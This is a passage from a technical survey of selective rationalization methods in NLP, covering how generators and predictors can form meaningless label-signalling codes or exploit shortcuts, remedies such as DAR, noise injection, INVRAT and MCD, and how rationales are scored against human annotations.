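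The method still works well in practice, as the comparison below shows, but it does not ensure that the selected words are about the right aspect. For the cleanliness of one hotel, FR selected words about the breakfast and the friendly staff, which are positive but irrelevant.

### A judge trained on full texts

A predictor that has learned meaningless patterns may be unable to classify an ordinary review. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* by giving full hotel reviews to RNP's predictor, which had been trained only on rationales. It labelled every review negative for cleanliness, and it recognised 1% of the positive reviews for service and 66% for location. When they trained RNP with five different settings, the versions whose predictors did better on full reviews also tended to select better rationales.

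The failure on full reviews could have a more innocent cause, since a network trained on 15 words may simply not cope with 150. But it suggested a remedy. Their method, DAR (discriminatively aligned rationalization), first trains a classifier on full texts and then freezes it. During joint training, the frozen classifier also reads each rationale, and its loss goes to the generator:

generator: CE(Y, pred(Z)) + CE(Y, frozen(Z)) + penalties

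The predictor trains on its own loss as before. The frozen classifier never trains on the generator's selections, so it cannot learn a code hidden in them. Suppose the predictor can infer the label from selected full stops with a loss of 0.05, while the frozen classifier does no better than chance and has a loss of 0.69. The generator's total loss is then 0.74, compared with 0.40 if it selects real evidence that gives each network a loss of 0.20.

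Using a frozen classifier trained on full texts works only if its predictions on fragments are also sensible. REAL-X avoids this problem by training its predictor on random subsets of the input. A frozen classifier also doesn't prevent the generator from selecting real evidence, which is enough for the classifier, along with a full stop that signals the label to the predictor.

Liu and colleagues state a theorem that DAR's predictor gives the same output for a rationale as for the full text when all the losses reach their optimum. This doesn't follow, because none of the losses involves the predictor's output on a full text. In their experiments, though, the predictor classified full reviews well in most cases.

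The next table compares F1 for FR and DAR when each selects about as many words as people marked. The RNP figures come from the FR paper.

| Dataset | RNP | FR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 72.3% | 82.8% | 79.8% |
| Beer, smell | 58.1% | 73.4% | 74.4% |
| Beer, palate | 65.5% | 67.0% | 66.6% |
| Hotel, location | 47.1% | 57.1% | 56.0% |
| Hotel, service | 33.5% | 44.8% | 48.4% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6% | 38.7% | 39.5% |

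Both methods beat RNP on every dataset, and neither is clearly better than the other. DR, whose only change is to slow the predictor down, scored higher than both of them on four of the six datasets. With BERT, DAR reached an F1 of 72.8% for beer appearance, compared with 20.5% for RNP, but DAR scored higher with recurrent networks.

### Starting from a planted code

The most direct test of these methods starts with a generator that already signals the label through a meaningless pattern. Liu and colleagues first trained the generator to select the first word of a review only if the review was positive. They stopped once this signal matched the label in more than a set share of reviews, then trained the generator jointly with a new predictor on the palate aspect of the reviews. The DAR paper repeated the test.

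| Planted code matches the label in | RNP, label accuracy | RNP, F1 | FR, F1 | DAR, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| over 60% of reviews | 87.2% | 43.9% | 59.6% | 55.7% |
| over 65% | 83.9% | 42.7% | 63.4% | 53.6% |
| over 70% | 84.1% | 10.8% | 58.1% | 51.2% |
| over 75% | 87.6% | 8.8% | 51.0% | 49.7% |

In the last row, RNP's rationales agree with the human marks less than random selection would, yet its predictions are as accurate as in the first row. Unlike the 95% accuracy in the experiment with arbitrary words, this accuracy holds on test reviews, so here the generator is passing the label to the predictor. FR and DAR agree somewhat less with the human marks than in the first row but still select most of the evidence. The test may favour FR, because training its generator to recognise the label also trains the encoder its predictor will use.

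*Learnable Game-theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-centric Self-explanation Rationalization* (2025) attributes the problem to the generator instead. It argues that the generator stops exploring new selections and training settles in an equilibrium with correct predictions and useless rationales. Its method, PoRat, therefore changes how the generator selects words. The two explanations are compatible, since training doesn't push the generator to explore if the predictor already rewards its code. But the results for FR and DAR suggest that changing the feedback can be enough for the generator to recover from a bad start.

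### Replacing selected words with noise

*Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) makes codes unreliable by replacing some of the selected words with random words from the vocabulary before the predictor reads them. This happens only during training. At test time, the predictor reads the rationale unchanged.

Unimportant words are the most likely to be replaced. The measure of importance is TF-IDF, which is high for words that occur often in one text but in few others. If wᵢ is the score of word i and w_max is the highest score in the text, the probability of replacing word i is

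p · L · (w_max − wᵢ) / Σⱼ (w_max − wⱼ)

L is the number of words in the text, and p is the average share of those words that would be replaced if the generator selected all of them. If p = 0.2 and the average score in a review is a fifth of the highest, a full stop with a score near zero has a 25% chance of being replaced, a word with half the highest score has a 12.5% chance, and the highest-scoring word is never replaced.

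A code based on one full stop would then fail in a quarter of the training examples, but a generator that selected three full stops would lose all of them less than 2% of the time. With noise, the generator therefore has to select more tokens to make a code reliable, but it can still use one.

Storek and colleagues tested noise on a version of A2R that uses BERT. They built a new benchmark because BeerAdvocate had asked for its reviews to be withdrawn. It has 40,000 IMDB reviews for training and 2,000 human-marked reviews for testing. The table shows averages over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

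| Dataset | F1 without noise | F1 with noise | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New film benchmark | 27.6% (3.0) | 33.3% (0.8) | 82.4% | 87.9% |
| ERASER film reviews | 36.4% (2.8) | 38.6% (0.6) | 84.0% | 85.7% |
| MultiRC | 19.3% (1.8) | 23.8% (1.4) | 66.1% | 66.4% |
| FEVER | 36.7% (0.5) | 39.5% (2.5) | 82.1% | 78.2% |

On the new benchmark, noise helped most when training could adjust BERT's weights in the generator. With those weights fixed, noise raised F1 only from 30.0% to 30.5%. Without noise, the adjustable generator did worse than the fixed one, which fits the idea that a more powerful generator is better at finding codes. However, on MultiRC and FEVER the generator selects whole sentences and cannot pick out a lone full stop, so some of the gain there probably has another cause, perhaps that noise makes it harder for the predictor to overfit.

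The gains were less reliable when Liu and colleagues used noise with RNP and small recurrent networks. Compared with plain RNP, the noise raised F1 in seven of twelve settings and lowered it in five, including all three palate settings.

Noise also discourages the generator from selecting common words that belong to the evidence. For example, Storek and colleagues' model left "film" out of "the film is cast perfectly". The same could happen to "not", which is common in all kinds of reviews but can reverse a verdict. The best noise level varied by dataset, from p = 0.05 on FEVER to 0.3 on MultiRC.

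### A hostile selector and a guarantee

None of these methods guarantees that the selected words are informative. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, prove such a guarantee under certain assumptions. They adapt an idea from interactive proofs, in which a verifier checks evidence from a source it cannot trust. *Arthur* is the predictor, *Merlin* is a generator that selects evidence for the correct class, and *Morgana* is a generator that tries to make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur does not know which generator made a selection and may answer "Don't know".

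Suppose the task is to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and both kinds show sea and sky. Merlin could select the sea for boats and the sky for islands, but Morgana could then select the sky in a boat picture and make Arthur answer "island". Arthur therefore learns to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to select the boat or the island itself. Morgana has the same role as the attacker in A2I, except that A2I's predictor has no "Don't know" answer and has to output a probability of 50% instead.

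The guarantee concerns *average precision*. For each feature Merlin selects, precision is the share of all inputs containing that feature that belong to the same class as the input he selected it from. This is averaged over his selections and doesn't involve human marks. For a full stop, precision is about 50%, however well a predictor has learned to infer the class from Merlin's choice of it. The measure therefore captures the information about the label in the selected words themselves and excludes any that the act of selection adds.

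Let ε_c be the share of cases in which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's selection, and ε_s the share in which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong one, each taken for the worse of the two classes. Then

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. If both error rates are 5% and B, κ and α are all 1, average precision is at least 90%, so the selections carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the label on average.

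The other two quantities contain the main assumptions. α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs where a misleading feature exists. If Morgana searches poorly, Arthur seems harder to fool than it is, and the resulting low α weakens the bound. Morgana can try every selection when there are few features. When there are too many for that, Wäldchen and colleagues argue that α should be high if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's.

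κ, the *asymmetric feature correlation*, measures whether features that are spread over many inputs in one class are concentrated in a few inputs in the other. In their example, six pictures in the first class each show a different fruit, and a seventh shows six fish. In the second class, six pictures each show one of those fish, and a seventh shows all six fruits. Every fruit and every fish appears once in each class, so none is informative by itself. But Merlin can select a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second, and both this scheme's failures and Morgana's opportunities are limited to the two crowded pictures. Here κ is 6. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that an adversary reading the complement would miss this scheme too.

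Nobody knows how to calculate κ for a realistic collection of texts. With error rates of 5%, the guaranteed precision falls from 90% to 71% if κ is 6, and to a useless 44% if κ is 20. The only general limit on κ is the number of possible selections in one input, which is 132 for an unbroken phrase of 14 words in a 145-word review. If κ were that high and ε_c were still 5%, guaranteeing 90% precision would require that Morgana fool Arthur in no more than about one review in 2,600. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ is small in practice, and conjecture that Merlin would have trouble finding the harmful features even if κ were large.

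The theorem also assumes two classes and a single correct class for every input, which is doubtful for reviews. A2I's results cannot be used directly in the formula. An attack success rate of 50% and a label accuracy of 85% would guarantee a precision of only 48%, even if κ and α were both 1, because a predictor that must choose a class is wrong about half the time when it guesses.

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound on pairs of handwritten digits. It stayed below the measured precision, as a lower bound should, and was close to it for large selections but loose for very small ones.

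A second experiment, with census data, shows what Morgana contributes. Arthur was trained to accept only men, and Merlin, who could show Arthur one attribute, was penalised for revealing the person's sex. When Morgana had no influence on training, Merlin selected education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur continued to discriminate while the explanations looked harmless. When Arthur also had to resist Morgana, Merlin went back to selecting sex despite the penalty. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide the person's sex again, but accuracy then fell to 45%, so the discrimination no longer worked.

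*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the approach by applying the bound to one class at a time and letting Merlin select from a list of concepts instead of raw inputs. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to text. Here Arthur is a language model that answers questions from retrieved passages, while Merlin supplies helpful evidence and Morgana supplies misleading context.

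## Shortcuts in the training data

*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows a beer review written in a smoky bar, where the reviewer could smell only "a malty cherry whiff". RNP, trained to predict the smell rating, correctly predicted a positive one but selected only words about how the beer felt in the mouth. This can happen even when both networks work as intended. People who like how a beer feels tend to like its smell too, so those words are evidence for the label even though they are not the reason for it.

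Such evidence is called a *shortcut* or a *spurious correlation*. A shortcut is in the data before training starts, unlike the correlations that a generator creates through its own selections, which Liu and colleagues studied with A2I. A rationale that selects a shortcut still shows which words the predictor used, so whether it is a bad rationale depends on what the reader wants to learn from it.

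### Training on unusual reviews

In the beer data, Lei and colleagues measured an average correlation of 63.5% between pairs of aspect ratings. The highest, between taste and the overall score, was 79.1%. They expected such correlations to confuse the model, so they selected a subset of reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicts its rating from the other four. They then added reviews to the subset, starting with those with the largest prediction errors, until the correlation within it rose sharply.

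This left only 5% to 6% of the reviews for each aspect. Even in its subset, the taste rating had a correlation above 50% with the overall score, so they dropped that aspect. The high precision they reported for the other three therefore comes from models trained on reviews chosen to make the task easier.

RNP does much worse on the original, correlated reviews. For appearance, Liu and colleagues quote an F1 of 72.3% on the decorrelated data, where RNP selected about as many words as people marked, and 42.0% on the correlated data, where it selected 20% of the words. Some of this drop is avoidable, since FR, the method with a shared encoder, has no special defence against shortcuts, but its F1 fell only from 82.8% to 79.6%. For palate, FR's F1 fell much further, from 67.0% to 45.3%.

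Decorrelation also requires ratings for the competing aspects. Film reviews with a single positive or negative label have no such ratings, so researchers could not build a decorrelated subset from them in the same way.

### What labels cannot settle

Chang and colleagues give an example with three sentences, each either favourable or unfavourable. Each matches the smell rating 90% of the time, so all three predict it equally well. The first describes the smell and influences the rating. The second gives the overall verdict, which the rating influences. The third describes the palate and has no direct link to the rating but correlates with the other two.

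Maximising mutual information gives no reason to prefer the smell sentence to the verdict, and no other use of the labels could either. Swapping the two leaves every probability in the example unchanged, so the data would be the same whichever one caused the label. To choose between them, a method needs something besides texts and labels, either extra data or an assumption.

### Invariant rationalization

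Chang and colleagues bring in *environments*, groups of training examples in which the texts have different distributions. Different beer brands could serve as environments, since some brands look better and others feel better in the mouth. The method, INVRAT, assumes that the real reason predicts the label equally well in every environment, and that shortcuts do not. Its objective is

maximise I(Y; Z) subject to Y ⊥ E | Z

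where E is the environment. The condition says that once we know the rationale Z, the environment gives no further information about the label Y.

Suppose the smell sentence in the example is favourable in 50% of reviews in one environment and 60% in another. In both, a review with a favourable smell sentence has a 90% chance of a positive rating. But positive ratings are more common in the second environment, so the chance of a positive rating given a favourable verdict rises from 90% to 92.6%, and the chance of a negative rating given an unfavourable verdict falls from 90% to 86.7%. The verdict on its own therefore fails the condition.

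To enforce the condition, INVRAT trains two predictors on the same rationale, and only one of them also receives the environment. The generator minimises

L_i + λ · max(0, L_i − L_e)

plus the usual penalties. L_i is the loss of the predictor without the environment, and L_e is the loss of the predictor with it. If the environment helps, L_e is lower and the generator pays for the difference.

The environments must differ a lot for this to work in practice. In the example, knowing the environment lowers the loss on the verdict by less than 0.002 bits, which a trained network could easily miss. The condition also allows a rationale with both the smell sentence and the verdict, because the verdict depends on the rating in the same way in both environments. Together they carry 0.74 bits about the label, compared with 0.53 for the smell sentence alone. Only a tight length limit, or environments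 in which the verdict relates differently to the rating, would remove the verdict.

Chang and colleagues first tested INVRAT with a planted shortcut. They added commas and full stops to IMDB film reviews so that the mark matched the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. In the test reviews, it matched only 10% or 30% of the time. RNP selected the added punctuation in 78.24% of test reviews and reached 72.25% accuracy, while INVRAT never selected it and reached 87.05%. Chang and colleagues left out the complement predictor because it can use any punctuation the generator leaves unselected, which would force the generator to select the punctuation.

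For beer, they again used a regression to measure how well the ratings of the other aspects predicted each review's target rating, but they trained on the most predictable half of the reviews, split into two environments. This makes the test harder than training on ordinary data. The table shows each method's precision when it selects 20 words.

| Aspect | RNP | With complement predictor | INVRAT |
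|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13.5% | 15.6% | 58.0% |
| Smell | 34.3% | 35.7% | 42.7% |
| Palate | 19.8% | 20.7% | 44.0% |

RNP's precision for appearance was below the roughly 18% that random selection would reach, yet its validation accuracy was 77.7%, not far from INVRAT's 81.3%. When Chang and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess which aspect a rationale was about, the workers also guessed most accurately from INVRAT's rationales.

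But in both experiments, the validation data had weaker shortcuts than the training data. In the IMDB validation data, the added punctuation was unrelated to the label. Anyone who tunes a model this way must already know enough about the shortcut to collect examples without it. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) points out that the general approach behind INVRAT has guarantees only under restrictive assumptions. INVRAT remains useful when people know roughly where the bias lies, and *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies the same three networks to toxic language detection.

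### Adjusting for a common cause

Liu and colleagues explain the link between taste and smell by a common cause, such as the brand's reputation. Their causal graph is

taste comment ← brand → smell comment → smell rating

Suppose half the brands are good. Reviews comment favourably on each aspect of a good brand 90% of the time and of a bad brand 10% of the time, and the smell rating matches the smell comment 90% of the time. Then a review with a favourable taste comment has an 82% chance of a favourable smell comment and a 75.6% chance of a positive smell rating, even though taste has no effect on that rating.

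If the data include the brand, *backdoor adjustment* removes this correlation. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) gives the standard formula:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_c P(Y | X = x, C = c) · P(C = c)

Here "do" means setting X to a value instead of observing it, and C is the common cause, or *confounder*. The formula computes the prediction separately for each kind of brand, then averages over all brands. Good brands have an 82% chance of a positive smell rating and bad brands 18%, regardless of the taste comment. The average is 50%, so taste correctly has no effect on the predicted smell rating. The same calculation for a favourable smell comment gives 90%.

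*Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) bases its method, Inter-RAT, on this formula. In its example from criminal law, a court convicted a defendant of manslaughter after a punch led to a fatal fall, but a classifier may predict intentional homicide because that charge is more common and often comes with words about violence and death. The classifier can then ignore the words that show negligence. Inter-RAT adjusts the generator's selection probabilities for a confounder that influences both the text and the rationale. Yue and colleagues also argue that the limit on length creates another spurious correlation between rationale and label, and they adjust for that too.

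The confounder is rarely in the data, so Yue and colleagues use the set of labels as a partly observed substitute. This requires the labels to capture whatever links the relevant and irrelevant words, but a smell rating does not show whether a beer comes from a famous brand. The backdoor formula also cannot adjust for anything that X affects. If the text determines the label, as in the beer graph, the label cannot be used for adjustment.

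### Making the complement irrelevant

Liu and colleagues propose a criterion that needs neither environments nor an observed confounder. In the beer graph, the only path from the taste comment to the smell rating runs through the smell comment, so once we know the smell comment, the taste comment adds no information about the rating. The smell comment *d-separates* the other two, meaning that it blocks every path between them. The taste comment does not d-separate the smell comment from the smell rating, because even if we know that the taste comment is favourable, the chance of a positive smell rating is either 90% or 10%, depending on the smell comment.

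Their criterion, minimum conditional dependence (MCD), therefore selects the rationale that leaves the least dependence between the label and the rest of the text once the rationale is known. They prove that, if the label does not cause any part of the text, this dependence is zero exactly when the rationale contains every direct cause of the label in the text. Such a rationale can also contain other words, so the limit on length has to exclude them.

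The table applies both criteria to the beer graph, measured in bits.

| Rationale | Information about the label | Dependence left in the complement |
|---|---|---|
| Taste comment | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Smell comment | 0.53 | 0 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0 |

Mutual information gives partial credit for the taste comment, whereas MCD has a fixed target of zero, which the taste comment misses. But the two numbers in each row always add up to 0.53, the information in the whole text. In general, the measure that Liu and colleagues use, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(Y | X) and P(Y | Z), averages to

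I(Y; X) − I(Y; Z)

The first term is fixed by the data, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the mutual information. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* defines sufficiency as zero divergence. With ideal predictors, the new criterion would rank rationales the same way as the old one.

The practical difference must therefore come from training. In MCD, one predictor learns to predict the label from both the rationale and the full text. The generator then tries to make the two predictions agree:

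predictor: CE(Y, pred(Z)) + CE(Y, pred(X))

generator: KL(pred(X), pred(Z)) + penalties

Because the predictor also trains on full reviews, it can learn from smell comments even while the generator selects only taste comments. This makes it easier for the generator to switch to the better evidence. However, a predictor that relies on taste comments in full reviews would still reward the generator for selecting them.

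The next table shows F1 on the correlated beer reviews, with about 10% of the words selected.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 23.6% | 37.6% | 24.0% |
| INVRAT | 36.2% | 40.1% | 39.5% |
| Inter-RAT | 54.6% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
| FR | 52.6% | 52.1% | 42.3% |
| MCD | 63.9% | 65.8% | 53.1% |

MCD is well ahead on every aspect, and also led at selection rates of 20% and 30%. FR nearly equals Inter-RAT and beats INVRAT even though, unlike them, it doesn't target shortcuts. Much of RNP's trouble with correlated reviews thus seems to come from how its networks learn together, which fits the training explanation for MCD. MCD's result on the planted first-word code also fits that explanation. When the code matched the label in over 75% of reviews, MCD still reached an F1 of 63.1%, compared with 51.0% for FR.

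Outside the beer reviews, the gains are harder to attribute to avoiding shortcuts. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) compared the methods on five other datasets. On film reviews, F1 was 28.1% for the plain method and between 28.6% and 29.1% for INVRAT, Inter-RAT and MCD. On FEVER, F1 was 25.4% for the plain method and between 41.4% and 44.6% for those three, but an information bottleneck method, which does not target shortcuts, reached 42.7%.

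MCD also relies on Liu and colleagues' assumption that the smell rating does not influence the overall verdict, whereas Chang and colleagues' causal graph includes that influence. If it exists, the verdict tells us something about the rating even after we know the smell comment, so MCD would favour selecting the verdict too. We cannot tell from the labels which graph is correct. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024), a follow-up, keeps MCD's causal graph and aims to make the generator no more likely to select non-causal words than plain noise.

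### Rewriting the reviews

*Counterfactual data augmentation* changes the training data instead of the objective. Plyler, Green and Chi (2022), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, first train an ordinary rationale extractor. They then make a copy of each review with the label flipped, using a language model to rewrite the selected words to match. For example, "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic" is labelled positive for smell. In its negative copy, the beer smells terrible but still tastes fantastic. Praise of the taste then appears equally often with both labels, so it is less useful to a second extractor trained on the originals and copies.

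This works only if the first extractor usually selects the right sentence. If it selects the taste sentence, the copy says that the beer smells great but tastes terrible, which weakens the real evidence and preserves the shortcut.

*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) repeats the procedure, using each new extractor to make the next set of copies. It replaces one selected sentence per review with a sentence selected from a review with the opposite label, taken from the 10% of rationales that the model classified most confidently. Even a wrong selection can help. Replacing the taste sentence with "It smells terrible" makes the review contradict itself, but it doesn't teach the next extractor that bad taste means a bad smell rating.

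Suppose the smell sentence matches the label 90% of the time and the taste sentence 85%, and let α be the share of reviews in which the extractor selects the wrong one. Under the paper's assumptions, the match rates in the new training data are

smell: (1 − α) · 0.90 + α · 0.50

taste: (1 − α) · 0.50 + α · 0.85

| Wrong selections (α) | Smell matches the label | Taste matches the label |
|---|---|---|
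| 0% | 90% | 50% |
| 27% | 79% | 59% |
| 60% | 66% | 71% |

When 27% of the selections are wrong, the gap between the two sentences grows from 5 points to 20, so the next extractor should make fewer mistakes. When more than about 53% are wrong, the shortcut becomes the better predictor. The paper proves that, in this simplified setting, repetition reduces the error whenever it starts below a threshold that depends on the amount of data. If the error starts above the threshold, repetition pushes the extractor towards the shortcut.

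The table shows precision over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Aspect | No augmentation | One round | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 47.5% (21.3) | 62.9% (23.1) | 66.6% (17.5) |
| Beer, smell | 56.0% (10.8) | 77.8% (11.9) | 93.6% (2.8) |
| Beer, palate | 23.1% (3.9) | 24.7% (5.4) | 37.6% (21.0) |
| Hotel, location | 71.0% (4.1) | 84.7% (2.2) | 88.0% (0.8) |
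| Hotel, service | 66.8% (4.3) | 70.0% (5.4) | 74.0% (4.5) |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 55.8% (2.7) | 53.9% (15.7) | 56.0% (17.1) |

The gains for smell and location are large and consistent. For cleanliness, the average hardly changed but the spread grew from 2.7 to 17.1 points, which is consistent with repetition improving some runs and making others worse. Most of the gain for palate is also uncertain, probably because its starting precision was low. All runs finished within five rounds, but each round requires training several new models.

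The method also assumes that the desired evidence is the most informative part of the text, but does not check this. In another test, on restaurant reviews written by a language model, Plyler and Chi did not decide in advance which aspect should explain the label. Two of the three runs selected the food, and the third selected a different aspect.

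## How rationales are scored

Whether Plyler and Chi's third run on the restaurant reviews failed depends on the measure. Even if its predictions were as accurate as those of the two runs that selected text about the food, it would score lower on agreement with human annotators' marks on the food sentences.

Accuracy is the share of texts that the predictor classifies correctly from the rationale. Overlap measures how well the selected words match the words people marked, usually by precision, recall and F1. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores in ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, instead measure changes in a classifier's confidence.

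The overlap score depends on what counts as a match. ERASER compares passages as well as single words. It divides the number of words that two passages share by the number that appear in either, and counts a result above 0.5 as a match. If a person marks the six words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and the generator selects four of them in a row, the result is 4/6, which is a match, but three words would give exactly 0.5, which is not. On movie reviews, the method of Lei and colleagues, trained without human marks, had an F1 of 0.322 for words but only 0.012 for passages. With human marks in training, the figures were 0.285 and 0.124. The version trained without marks did slightly better on single words but almost never recovered most of a marked passage.

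Human annotators also disagree about which words belong in a rationale. When DeYoung and colleagues compared annotators with the majority or with a dataset's existing annotations, F1 ranged from 0.62 on BoolQ to 0.87 on FEVER, so a system with an F1 of 0.6 may be closer to human performance than it looks.

### Two ERASER scores for one review

The ERASER scores are

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale)

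comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(complement)

Each p is the probability of the class that the classifier predicts from the full text. The example is an invented review: "Pours a bright amber with a thick white head. Smells of wet cardboard. Lovely lacing down the glass." The task is to predict the appearance rating, and the rationale is "bright amber with a thick white head". The table gives invented probabilities of a positive rating for two models, with the resulting scores.

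| | Classifier trained on full reviews | Predictor trained only on rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Rationale | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Complement | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Sufficiency (low is good) | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 0.30 | −0.10 |

In the first column, the rationale gives almost the same confidence as the full review, and removing it lowers the confidence by 0.30. The complement still contains the praise for the lacing, which limits the drop.

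The second model was never trained on full reviews, so its output for one is close to arbitrary. Here it predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.60, so both scores are calculated for the negative class. Sufficiency is 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57, and comprehensiveness is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10. By these scores the rationale is useless, yet the system predicted a positive rating from it with 97% confidence. The scores evaluate the prediction from the full review, which the system never makes in normal use. This can happen in practice. When Liu and colleagues gave RNP's predictor full texts, it correctly classified only 1% of the hotel reviews that were positive about service.

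For systems that predict from the selected words alone, DeYoung and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting only how much the selection overlaps with the words people marked. This doesn't show how much evidence remains in the unselected words. Training a separate network on those words, as *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* does, is a better way to find out.

An ordinary classifier has the opposite problem, because it was trained on full texts and may behave unpredictably on fragments. A drop in confidence can then come from the odd input rather than from missing evidence. Training the evaluator on random subsets of the input reduces this problem. *Tree-of-Evidence* (Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues, 2026) still uses ERASER's measures for predictions from hospital records. It trains its predictor on all the evidence, freezes it, and only then trains the part that selects hours of measurements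 and pieces of radiology reports. The predictor's full-input prediction is therefore meaningful, but it was not trained on small selections.

The scores are also easy to inflate. Hsia and colleagues added a component that detects whether the input is a full text, a rationale or a complement, so the model can change its confidence accordingly. On Evidence Inference, comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention-based highlights and from 0.05 to 0.65 for randomly chosen ones, while F1 for the labels stayed at 58.2%. A high score is therefore weak evidence in favour of a method that could have optimised the score directly.

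### Accuracy against overlap

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues reject accuracy as a measure of rationales because a predictor can be accurate even if the generator selects meaningless words. They rely mainly on overlap with the words people marked, scored by F1. On hotel service reviews, RNP had an accuracy of 97.5% and an F1 of 33.5%, while RNP with A2I had an accuracy of 97.0% and an F1 of 47.1%. The annotated test set has 200 reviews, so the difference in accuracy is one review.

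In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel argue against scoring rationales by their overlap with human annotations. Suppose an extractor trained on biased radiology reports selects the name of a hospital as its rationale for predicting cancer. A doctor would have marked the symptoms, so the overlap is zero. But the rationale correctly shows what the model learned, which gives the reader a reason not to trust the prediction. Dai and Goebel therefore prefer to measure accuracy at a fixed selection rate. This also allows a model to find patterns that people don't know about, and it needs no costly annotation.

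Each side's example reveals a problem with the other's measure. Suppose half of the radiology reports are labelled as cancer, and three extractors each predict the label correctly 90% of the time. One selects symptoms, one selects hospital names, and one selects a full stop for cancer and a comma otherwise.

| Selection | Accuracy | Overlap with human marks | How often the words indicate the right label across all reports |
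|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 90% | High | 90% |
| Hospital names | 90% | Zero | 90% |
| Punctuation | 90% | Zero | 50% |

Accuracy does not distinguish the punctuation code from the other two. Fixing the selection rate does not help, because a code needs only one word, and a tighter limit puts real evidence at a greater disadvantage. Overlap is low for the code, but also for the hospital names, which give the reader true and useful information about the data. The score in the last column separates all the informative selections from the code. It depends only on the words, not on which extractor selected them, and evaluators trained on random subsets are meant to estimate it.

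The experiment with arbitrary selections only weakly supports Liu and colleagues' argument, because measuring accuracy on new reviews would have revealed the failure. The experiment with the planted first-word code is more convincing, because RNP stayed accurate on test reviews while its F1 against human annotations fell to 8.8%.

The hospital example matters less for the data Liu and colleagues used, because they trained on the decorrelated beer reviews, which have fewer biases for a model to expose. On the original, correlated reviews, an extractor that selects taste comments to predict the smell rating has found a real pattern, but it gets no credit when rationales are scored by overlap.

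Accuracy also becomes uninformative when a task is easy. On IMDB, Dai and Goebel's large model lost almost no accuracy when limited to a tenth of the text, which leaves little room to compare rationales. The limit mattered more on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures they sorted into 20 broad classes, where accuracy fell from 0.947 to 0.830 with about 15% of each picture. Liu and colleagues found in *Breaking Free from MMI* that accuracy rises only slowly once about 60% of the marked words are present, so it is a poor way to tell a partial rationale from a complete one.

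Dai and Goebel acknowledge that the two networks can develop a covert code, and they consider studies with human users a valuable addition. Liu and colleagues report accuracy alongside overlap. The disagreement is thus mainly about whether to use accuracy or overlap to choose between methods, and neither is sufficient alone.

### What the beer benchmark measures

Overlap is only as informative as the human annotations used to compute it. In the beer data, annotators marked whole sentences. The annotated reviews average about nine sentences, and annotators marked 18.5% of the words for appearance, 15.6% for smell and 12.4% for palate. In an average review, that is between one and two sentences per aspect, and close to one for palate.

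In many reviews, the generator only has to find one sentence. For the appearance aspect, this is usually the first sentence, so a generator could score well by learning to select words by their position. The benchmark also favours unbroken passages over scattered words, and it poorly tests whether a method can collect evidence from several parts of a text.

The annotated reviews are also almost all positive, with 923 positive and 13 negative for appearance, 848 and 29 for smell, and 785 and 20 for palate. The training data contain equal numbers of both classes, but with so few negative reviews annotated, the overlap scores barely measure how well a generator selects rationales for negative ratings. The hotel test sets are balanced, with about 100 reviews of each class.

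Scores are also hard to compare between papers because researchers often copy the results of older methods instead of rerunning them. The same three F1 scores for RNP on the hotel reviews (47.1%, 33.5% and 31.6%) appear in the work on FR, DR and A2I. For RNP with BERT on beer appearance, *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* lists 20.0% and *Breaking Free from MMI* lists 25.2%, although both give a selection rate of about 10% and credit the same 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues.

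The results for A2I show how much this can matter. The first comparison with RNP used one random seed and copied RNP's figures for the hotel reviews. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues ran both methods with five seeds. The table shows F1 against human marks.

| Dataset | RNP, first comparison | With A2I | RNP, five seeds | With A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8% | 57.8% | 66.5% | 67.1% |
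| Beer, smell | 63.7% | 66.6% | 65.8% | 67.6% |
| Hotel, service | 33.5% | 47.1% | 46.8% | 47.1% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 36.5% |

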